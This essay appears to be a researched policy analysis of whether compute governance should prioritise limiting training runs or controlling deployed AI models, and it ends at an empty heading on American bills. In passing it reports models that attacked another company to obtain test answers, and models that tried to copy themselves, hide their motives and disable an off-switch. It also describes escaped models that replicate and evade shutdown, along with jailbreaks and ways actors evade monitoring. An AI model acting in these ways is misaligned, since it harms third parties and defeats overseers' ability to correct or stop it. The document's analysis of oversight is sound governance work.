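# Whether compute governance should put preventing dangerous training runs ahead of containing deployed AI models

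## What can be controlled before and after a model is trained

Compute governance means controlling AI chips to reduce the risks of advanced AI. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the processing they do. AI developers need compute for training runs, which produce a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, inference takes the larger share of AI compute because users send models millions of requests a day.

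A government with control over chips can limit training runs, so that a dangerous model is never created, or it can limit the hardware on which finished models run. People who work on compute governance disagree about which deserves priority. The training-first view is that it should concentrate on keeping anyone from training a dangerous model. The backstop view is that safeguards at the training stage will sometimes fail, so governments also need controls on running models.

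"Dangerous" has a broad meaning in this debate. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause large-scale harm itself, if it can substantially help someone build a model that does, or if someone could modify it into either. A model whose only danger is that it speeds up AI research could meet this definition. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, and he writes from that side of the argument.

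### Why chips and not weights

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, while chips are physical objects. Large AI work is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of power. Suppliers can also withhold chips, and only a handful of firms can design them, fabricate them or build the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits.

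Chips are also easier to control because most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips from the factory than to find chips that firms have already sold. He cautions that even if the large data centres kept their share, the number of untracked chips elsewhere could grow large enough for a serious training run.

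Compute is also easy to count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for the size of a run:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak that the chips reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half of that peak, the run used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is a generous margin. No comparable formula exists for how dangerous a model is, and the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy"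 for what a model can do in its guidelines.

Model weights are much harder to control. They are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and people can copy them like any other file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive. Developers also routinely make copies during training, when they run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save checkpoints. A developer that says it has deleted a dangerous model therefore has no good way to prove it. Tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker can sometimes read weights off the hardware through side channels (physical traces of what a chip is computing), and the developer is best placed to try this because it owns the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

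### From the chip order to the copied file

A company building a new frontier model starts by ordering chips. A government can block the sale through export controls, record the chips in a registry, or require chips that attest to their location. Barnett would also steer small buyers towards renting chips over the cloud, which keeps the hardware in a few trackable buildings. The company then connects its chips into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the networking between chips so that nobody could join very many of them into one machine.

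Pre-training comes next. This is the long run over a huge body of data that builds the model's general abilities. A state can demand notice of any run above a certain size, called a compute threshold, monitor it, or forbid it. Cloud companies can help, since a customer who rents a large cluster for weeks is easy to identify. More ambitious designs would put the chips under joint control, so that no party could start a risky run alone. The introductory site AISafety.info compares this to permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. Many of these chip-level mechanisms are still speculative.

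Once pre-training ends, a capable model exists, and control over hardware can no longer undo that. The developer then adjusts the model's behaviour and sharpens particular skills in post-training. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It typically uses under 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a regulator who watches only for giant jobs would miss it. That figure covers fine-tuning only, and other post-training work may use more compute.

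Once a model is trained, its developer may use it internally, before or without public release, and outsiders may know nothing about it. The relevant controls at this stage are inference controls, with which regulators monitor, limit or shut down the hardware or services that run the model. Internal use matters most for a model that can automate AI research, because it could help produce a more dangerous successor without ever being sold. If a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett wants, at a minimum, inference monitoring of that developer and surveillance to check that the weights are not moved. He concedes that someone may have taken them before the surveillance began.

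A company can release a model to the public by selling access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Even if the company keeps the weights, a thief or an insider may copy them. Once others have the weights, the only hardware worth controlling is whatever they run the model on, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

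### Three situations called "deployed"

People use the word "deployed" for all of this, which hides differences that matter a good deal for policy.

Usually, the developer serves the model from its own chips or those of a cloud partner. It can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and switch the model off, and a government that wants any of this done knows whom to contact. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that major providers already use the commercial technology behind fifteen of them in production. This readiness assumes that the deployer cooperates. Ansari rated none of the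 twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

In the second situation, others hold the model's weights because the developer published them, shared them with partners or had them stolen. Switching off the developer's servers doesn't affect those copies. The new holders can also fine-tune the model, which Ansari notes can remove its built-in safeguards. Some controls outside the model may still work. A cloud company can refuse to host it and a marketplace can delist it, but neither can stop a holder from running it on their own hardware if they have enough. If only a small group holds the model, Barnett thinks authorities might stop it from spreading further, though they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. After thousands of public downloads, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from running the model.

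An escaped model also runs on hardware that its developer does not control and cannot switch off. Unlike a stolen or published file, it needs no person to run it. It would obtain computing power for itself, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Researchers call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. Barnett notes that a model could have them, and spread widely, without being able to cause large-scale harm. If an escaped model could cause such harm, orders to its developer would be useless and there might be no operator to prosecute. Governments would have to find the machines running it or keep it from getting computing power. A later section considers whether they could.

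### What present rules measure

The EU has the main compute threshold now in force. *Article 51* of its AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's summary of the rules includes loss of control over the model in systemic risk. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

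The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. This is earlier than some critics suggest. Ansari, for example, writes that threshold regimes impose obligations when the training run is complete. Providers must then assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure throughout its life. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. A developer that complies with them may train the model without a licence.

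In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover current and planned training, safety test results, and who held the model weights and how they protected them. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically reach 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters and their locations. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

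Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a different trigger from its predecessor. It directs agencies to test models for advanced cyber capabilities and to offer developers a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Current US federal policy therefore focuses on finished or nearly finished models and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

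Neither the EU threshold nor the old American one counts the inference a finished model runs for its users. Ansari's survey lists both as not addressing inference, which is slightly inaccurate for the EU. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data for another model, the Commission counts the compute spent generating it, including discarded samples. But when a developer uses a larger "parent" model to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, the Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the parent. A small model can therefore inherit a lot of ability from a large one while its own compute total stays low.

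The bigger gap is inference scaling, which means getting more capability from a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it runs. He gives these figures as an illustration, without measurements. If they are anywhere near right, a model could fall well below the European threshold and perform like one above it.

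People who modify other people's models also mostly escape the thresholds. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that someone who alters an existing model normally becomes its legal provider in the EU only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning uses under 1%, so someone who downloads a model could remove its safeguards without coming close to that threshold.

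Ansari, citing earlier legal analysis, reports that the AI Act applies to systems that companies deploy internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for day-to-day inference.

### Where the two sides actually differ

Few people on either side want to govern one stage and ignore the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe AI applications. Barnett, who helped write that proposal, would permit inference on existing models but accepts that governments would have to monitor inference if anyone created a catastrophically dangerous model. Ansari, on the other side, wants a regime for inference but still considers training thresholds necessary for spotting models that may turn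 out to be highly capable.

Prevention and containment also need some of the same groundwork. A registry of chips helps to catch an illegal training run and to find the machines running a stolen model. The rest of the work differs. Diplomats can spend their time negotiating a ceiling on training or a right to inspect data centres that only run models. Engineers can work on proving that a cluster is not training anything new, or on detecting a forbidden model in small clusters all over the world. The question is whether limited political effort, money and technical work should go first into preventing the training run that would produce a dangerous model or into the means to contain such a model once it exists.

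## The case for stopping dangerous training runs first

According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while a cluster of only a few can run it. Training on that scale happens in large data centres, which inspectors can find and watch. Nobody can verify that every copy of a finished model is gone, so a government trying to contain a dangerous one would have to control every cluster capable of running it, including very small ones. Barnett concludes that never training the model would be far easier.

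### Finding clusters and proving deletion

Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues measure cluster size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. They think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence agencies can probably locate sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, frontier training is much easier to detect than running a finished model.

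Even a country that honestly deletes a model cannot prove to others that it has done so. Suppose the United States trained a model, decided it was too dangerous to keep and erased every copy. China could not confirm this and would have to assume that the Americans still had the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to verify that a deployed model is the one inspectors tested. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot easily tamper with, to compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model's weights and the code that runs them. Inspectors can then check that the fingerprint from testing matches the ones from training and deployment. The paper estimates that this is one to four years away and leaves open whether existing chips are secure enough. Even if the method worked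 perfectly, it would only show that a particular machine was running the tested model, and someone could still have another copy stored elsewhere. The destruction of chips is easier to verify, because an inspector can watch it and sign a certificate, as Scher and colleagues propose for surplus hardware.

The difficulty of deletion also explains why Barnett would deal with training first. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He rates states' refusal of inspections as reversible, because they could accept them later, and widespread untracked hardware as difficult to reverse. He gives his worst rating, "almost impossible", to creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can operate autonomously. If he is right, losing a year in diplomacy would do less lasting damage than allowing one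 dangerous training run.

Barnett's claim that prevention costs less is only about the cost and intrusiveness of enforcement. A halt also has large downsides, and Scher and colleagues list several: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspectors leak secrets, and losses for industry and financial markets. Someone who expects great medical or economic gains from the next generation of models could accept all of Barnett's argument about copying and still think prevention has greater downsides than containment.

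The hardware gap is also narrower in practice than the figures for training and running a model suggest. Scher and colleagues would allow only clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a leading open model, which takes up about one terabyte. Officials enforcing the proposed halt on training would already be looking for clusters not much larger than the ones that matter for containment. Inspecting the clusters they found would still be easier under a halt on training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

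### How much rests on the definition

This argument depends heavily on Barnett's broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous", which covers models that could cause harm directly, models that could help to build a harmful one, and models that someone could modify to cause harm.

Under a narrower definition that covered only direct harm, a regulator could allow a company to train a model that was harmless by itself but very good at AI research. Barnett worries that running such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress without another large training run. The model's discoveries would lower the compute needed for the next model, perhaps to below the regulator's ceiling. To prevent this, the regulator would have to monitor the research model every day, which is the expensive kind of oversight that prevention was meant to avoid. A regime that controls only training therefore has to stop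 developers before they reach models that can automate AI research. Barnett expects this to be hard, because developers have strong incentives to build such models and the danger is less obvious than with a model that could help design a weapon.

The part about modification is less precise, because almost any model could become dangerous with enough further training and Barnett does not specify how much modification counts. Scher and colleagues would forbid post-training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models, which sets a practical limit. A model would then be a problem if someone could make it dangerous with less than that. But by their own figures, this limit would be hard to police. They calculate that sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, at half of peak speed and with low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, the same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, and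 it would be too small to fall under monitoring.

A broad definition also includes models that would be very useful and pose no direct threat, so a government would have to forbid more. It also makes it more likely that a model meeting the definition already exists. Someone who doubts that automated research would speed up progress much has good reason to set a higher threshold than Barnett does, and would then permit many training runs that he would stop.

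### What the proposed agreement would do

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty, with commentary on each article, based on the view that preventing dangerous training runs should come first. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a new Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections.

| What the limit applies to | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
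| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any permitted training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Clusters of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Moved into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |

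Scher and colleagues set the ceiling on new training at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They chose this level because they think models trained below it with the algorithms of 2025 would not be dangerous, and because they want to leave some room for algorithms to improve. They describe all their numbers as best guesses. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what states already have.

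A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and the Technical Body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the ceiling.

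Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near the limit on clusters. A cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why Scher and colleagues think it can go unmonitored. Owners of larger clusters could keep using their chips for permitted work. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to check what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers will develop better ways to let chips run models but not train them.

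The draft also restricts research, which may be its most controversial part. If developers kept finding more efficient methods, they could build dangerous models below the ceiling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. States would therefore ban or control work on more capable general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to progress at the frontier. Governments could therefore interview them and track where they work, which would help expose a large secret programme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

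People could keep using existing models during a halt. Between 50 and 100 models were above the 10^24 ceiling in mid-2025, and many of them had public weights. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from running these, so the draft only limits how much more anyone may train them. Letting people keep the AI they have also makes a halt easier to accept politically. This approach depends on those models being safe enough to leave running.

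The draft would also leave the chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement could quickly start a forbidden run on hardware it already had. If states destroyed their chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues considered this option but prefer to rely on inspections and enforcement, because they want to keep the benefits of existing AI.

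### Pauses by the companies themselves

So far, restraint on training has come from the companies. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, is usually part of post-training. The pause therefore affected models that already existed and could not achieve Barnett's main goal of preventing a dangerous model from being created.

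Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, delaying the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

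This fits the training-first argument fairly well. If nobody can recall a stolen model, a developer should secure its systems before it has the model to protect. But Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, so it may start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Anthropic also restricted finished models. It paused the general release of some new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS.

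Amodei would like some of this to become law. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks in alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk was unacceptable. He would also require a waiting period before developers used a new model to help build its successor. A regulator with these powers could stop a run before it began, as Barnett wants, but would judge each case separately instead of enforcing a fixed ceiling.

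Outsiders can't easily tell what the voluntary delay amounts to. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The blog still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus for its stock-market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus is reasonable evidence that a delay took place, but little evidence of how long the delay would have been without the safety work or whether that work achieved anything.

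The same weakness affects other self-reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates developers' own reports of test results as easy to arrange within a year, but as giving "very little confidence" on their own. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to approve a large run on site before it started, so they would know its date and size. A rival government would need similar checks before it slowed down in return. Amodei himself considers six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If competitors cannot verify the delay, they have little reason to match it.

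### Would states agree?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

These reasons apply to different kinds of pause. The blogger thezvi observes that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause by the United States, or by Anthropic, that China did not join. A treaty that included China would largely answer that worry if inspectors could verify compliance. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build the technology safely. That belief matters more for the training-first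 view than competition with China does, because there is much less reason to prevent the next models if developers can make them safe.

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China are not worried enough to sign the agreement. They also accept that an American pause alone would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But they argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that states could build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with information exchanges and emergency hotlines. The United States has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The full agreement would go much further, requiring foreign inspectors in every large data centre.

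Arms control offers some hope. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. He also thinks satellite images, power use and purchase records could reveal something about military sites that a state would not open to inspectors. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them. Scher and colleagues mention all four cases and insist that even one such failure would be too many for an AI agreement. Their draft would therefore allow states to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It would be harder to get states to sign an agreement with that clause than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they would have to comply with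 it more consistently.

Political resistance is a serious problem for the proposal, but it does not automatically favour containment. Containing a dangerous model worldwide would also require inspectors, who would have to check smaller clusters and what people were doing with them. States that refused to open their training centres would probably refuse that too. Controls that one government can impose on its own companies are easier to start with, and they exist for both training and deployment. Most of Barnett's immediate recommendations are of this sort. He wants governments to track chips, fund monitoring technology and require developers to report what their models can do, none of which commits anyone to a halt.

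### Nobody can tell in advance which run is dangerous

A limit on training has to apply before anyone can test the model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limit on what a model can do, but no one can predict that with confidence before training, so they use compute instead. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also use compute in their proposal for a global "pause button", *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities can only check for kinds of failure people have already thought of, while a compute limit applies even if no one has foreseen the danger.

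The proposed ceiling also applies to many harmless runs. The dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP in 2025 did not cause a catastrophe, so the ceiling would have stopped many runs unnecessarily, at least as far as direct harm is concerned. It could also miss a dangerous run, because a more efficient method might produce the same abilities with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. Developers would run a broad set of ability tests, and the panel would lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The tests would help set the limit without having to detect every danger, though they would keep a large safety margin until testing improves.

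Barnett treats the uncertainty as a reason to act early. Nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, or can reliably predict before training what abilities a model will have, so governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return. This is a persuasive reason for caution, especially since governments can loosen a limit that proves too strict but can't undo a training run. However, it doesn't establish what the limit should be. Someone equally uncertain could defend 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP, depending on how they weighed the lost benefits against the risk.

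Amodei's risk assessment avoids part of this problem because a regulator can check, before a run starts, whether the developer's computers are secure, how it intends to train the model and whether it has a plan for monitoring it. The regulator still has to guess what the model will be able to do. thezvi supports the assessments but asks who would audit them, and worries that a company could satisfy the rules only on paper. A compute ceiling is cruder, but compliance with it is much harder to dispute.

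### A dangerous model may already exist

The draft treaty's permission to keep using existing models depends on a judgement from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that these models did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Barnett still described existing systems as not catastrophically dangerous, though he thought catastrophically dangerous ones could come soon.

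Under Barnett's definition, the relevant question is whether a model can substantially help to build a dangerous one, and that has become harder to judge. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude models lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Leading a quarter of the work at one company is still some way from building a successor without people. But no one has set a figure at which help becomes substantial, and reasonable people could already disagree about whether today's best models qualify.

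Even if a dangerous model already exists, there is still a case for limiting training. The next model could be more dangerous, and a ceiling would keep more companies and states from producing their own. But limiting training would no longer spare governments from having to control inference. Scher and colleagues say that governments have to control both once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, or can substantially automate AI development.

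Prevention is cheaper and more practical only until somebody trains the first dangerous model, and Barnett himself thinks governments may not recognise when this happens. A government that had worked only on training limits would then need inference controls at short notice, perhaps for a model that a company had been running internally for months.

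## The case for controls on running models

If a dangerous model gets past the limits on training, a government has to be able to slow it down, restrict who can use it or switch it off. People who hold the backstop view want governments to have the legal powers and equipment for this before an emergency.

### How a dangerous model could get through

Regulators could mistakenly allow a training run that produces a dangerous model. A state could train a model in secret. Or a thief could copy a model that its developer had trained lawfully and guarded, and a limit on the thief's own training would not help.

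The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance is also falling, by roughly a factor of three per year on the most demanding benchmarks, according to Ansari. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years, unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed progress. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance through inference scaling, which needs no further training.

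Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that as cheaper training increases the number of developers, it becomes less feasible to control which systems they build and how those systems spread. They add that such controls block good uses as well as bad ones. They therefore want societies to adapt, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For cyberattacks, this could mean refusing service to likely attackers, fixing weaknesses in a power company's software, and keeping backups so that the company can recover.

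Bernardi and colleagues offer adaptation as a complement to controls on development. Adaptation also only partly supports the case for inference controls, because much of it does not involve chips. A power company, for example, can repair its software whether or not anyone monitors the hardware that AI models run on. Someone who believes training limits will fail could reasonably fund cyber defence instead of compute governance.

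### Acting on what a model does

A model can cause harm only when someone runs it, so controls on inference apply at the last point before the harm, whatever went wrong earlier. They would work equally well against a stolen model, a secretly trained one and one that a regulator approved by mistake, as long as someone could control the hardware it ran on.

Models also run before they are finished, during reinforcement learning and when developers test them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Because no customer was involved, inference controls that covered only services sold to the public would have missed the attack.

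Intervening at the last point before harm can also be too late. If a model has already explained to someone how to build a weapon, that person still has the explanation after the model is switched off.

The best argument for inference controls is that they don't require anyone to predict what a model will be able to do. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) propose that developers plan for the possibility that some catastrophic risks will emerge only after release, as security teams plan for a break-in. Their plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. A later report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), explains that even strong tests before release may not be enough, because people later improve a model's performance, connect it to other software and find uses its developer never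 tested.

A developer can correct problems with a deployed model by restricting certain users, limiting how often they can use the model, disabling a feature, forbidding a type of use or, most severely, shutting the model down. It has to decide in advance what evidence would lead to each step, and keep logs continuously so that it has that evidence.

This flexibility makes false alarms less harmful. A developer that restricts a model and then finds that the danger was imaginary can restore access the same day. If a regulator wrongly forbids a training run, the public loses whatever the model would have done for them, and nobody ever learns that the decision was wrong. Flexibility helps less when a real danger is missed, because by the time it is discovered the model already exists and its weights may have leaked.

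Companies also have reasons to hesitate to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles to their scheme. A developer that takes its best model off the market loses sales to competitors that keep theirs running, and it must decide on early and uncertain evidence. These pressures are the main reason to give a government the power to order a shutdown.

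### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

The most detailed list of possible inference controls is Ansari's, published in September 2026. It contains six mechanisms for monitoring, which record what a system is doing; seven for verification, which show that the records are true; and seven for enforcement, which restrict the system. Ansari studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail and that of Amazon's Bedrock more briefly. The technology for fifteen of the mechanisms is already in production, and he expects two more to be ready in two or three years and another two in five to ten. He calls the remaining one speculative; it would measure the energy and cost of each request for regulators.

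One way providers monitor use is by checking who their customers are and keeping logs that link each request to an account, so that investigators can trace misuse later. All four providers do some version of this, but their checks are less thorough than those a bank has to do, and they don't keep the logs for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none, so an investigator who hears about a misuse two months later might find no record of it.

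Attestation uses the trusted execution environments described earlier to certify which model and code a chip ran. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support this, but none of the four providers offers it through the interface customers use to reach the models. Ansari blames the providers' product decisions and thinks a regulator could make it available within two or three years by requiring it.

What Ansari calls an inference-time off-switch is the enforcement mechanism closest to the popular idea of a kill switch. It lets a provider slow down a customer's access, suspend the customer, retire a version of the model or close the whole platform. Ansari counts it among the fifteen mechanisms that are ready, but his evidence is mostly ordinary business procedures, such as Anthropic's steps for suspending customers who break its rules and OpenAI's advance notice by email before it retires a model. These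 procedures show that providers can cut off access, but not that a provider could stop a misbehaving model everywhere within minutes.

Whether a control works also depends on who is trying to get around it. Ansari rated each of the twenty controls against four kinds of adversary at low, medium and high capability: the developer, the company or state that runs the model, its user, and someone who fine-tunes it. The controls do best against ordinary users. Thirteen are adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability and three against one of high capability.

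Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, Ansari rates none of the controls adequate, three partial and seventeen inadequate. Nearly all of the seventeen depend on a provider's platform to log requests, filter answers or suspend accounts, and a state with its own data centre doesn't need the platform. Attestation and the cryptographic signing of a model's actions are rated partial because the state would have to compromise the chip or the signing keys. Ansari also rates limits on how many requests a customer can make as partial, because a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That reason seems weak for a state that has enough hardware of its own.

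These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty for readiness, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two. The central finding doesn't depend much on individual ratings, since a state can ignore a control that exists only on someone else's servers. Ansari concludes that inference controls should complement hardware controls, which are the only way to reach a model running on a private machine.

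Ansari also notes that monitoring inference can mean reading what people type. Training limits mostly avoid this political difficulty because enforcing them means inspecting companies. He thinks the law would treat such monitoring more like the surveillance of communications than like financial reporting, and it is unclear whether existing privacy rules allow it. Most countries, however, have no frontier developers to regulate and can only really influence how people use models within their borders, so a policy that concentrated on training would leave them with little to do.

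### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States took a frontier model offline within a day. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned someone in the administration about jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a private letter at 5:21 p.m., and the model was offline by Friday.

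The letter barred foreigners from using the model, whether abroad or in the United States, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk. It relied on export control law, under which giving a controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country can count as exporting it. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American, so it suspended all of them, as Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* explains. The government imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Customers regained access on 1 July, after nineteen days.

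This is good evidence for the backstop view because it shows how quickly a government can restrict a deployed model. A government with no law written for the purpose stopped public use of the most powerful model on the market in hours, and the company complied. No training limit could have done this, because the model already existed and the worry was how people could use it through jailbreaks.

The way the government found the problem is less reassuring. If the published account is right, it learned of the jailbreak because a chief executive happened to know about it and decided to report it by phone, not through any system for monitoring models. The legal tool was also a poor fit. An order about foreigners cut off every American customer, while Anthropic's American employees could apparently have gone on using the model internally. Someone worried about a model that speeds up AI research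 would have put limits on internal use ahead of limits on customers.

It is also weak evidence about escaped models. Anthropic had the weights, knew which machines were running them and chose to obey. It kept the weights throughout the nineteen days, which is why it could restore the service so quickly. The letter would have had no effect on a stolen or escaped copy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that strong systems in general run across many computers, so switching off individual servers may not stop them. Semafor adds that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off-switch. A later section covers emergency measures against escaped models.

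### Three American bills

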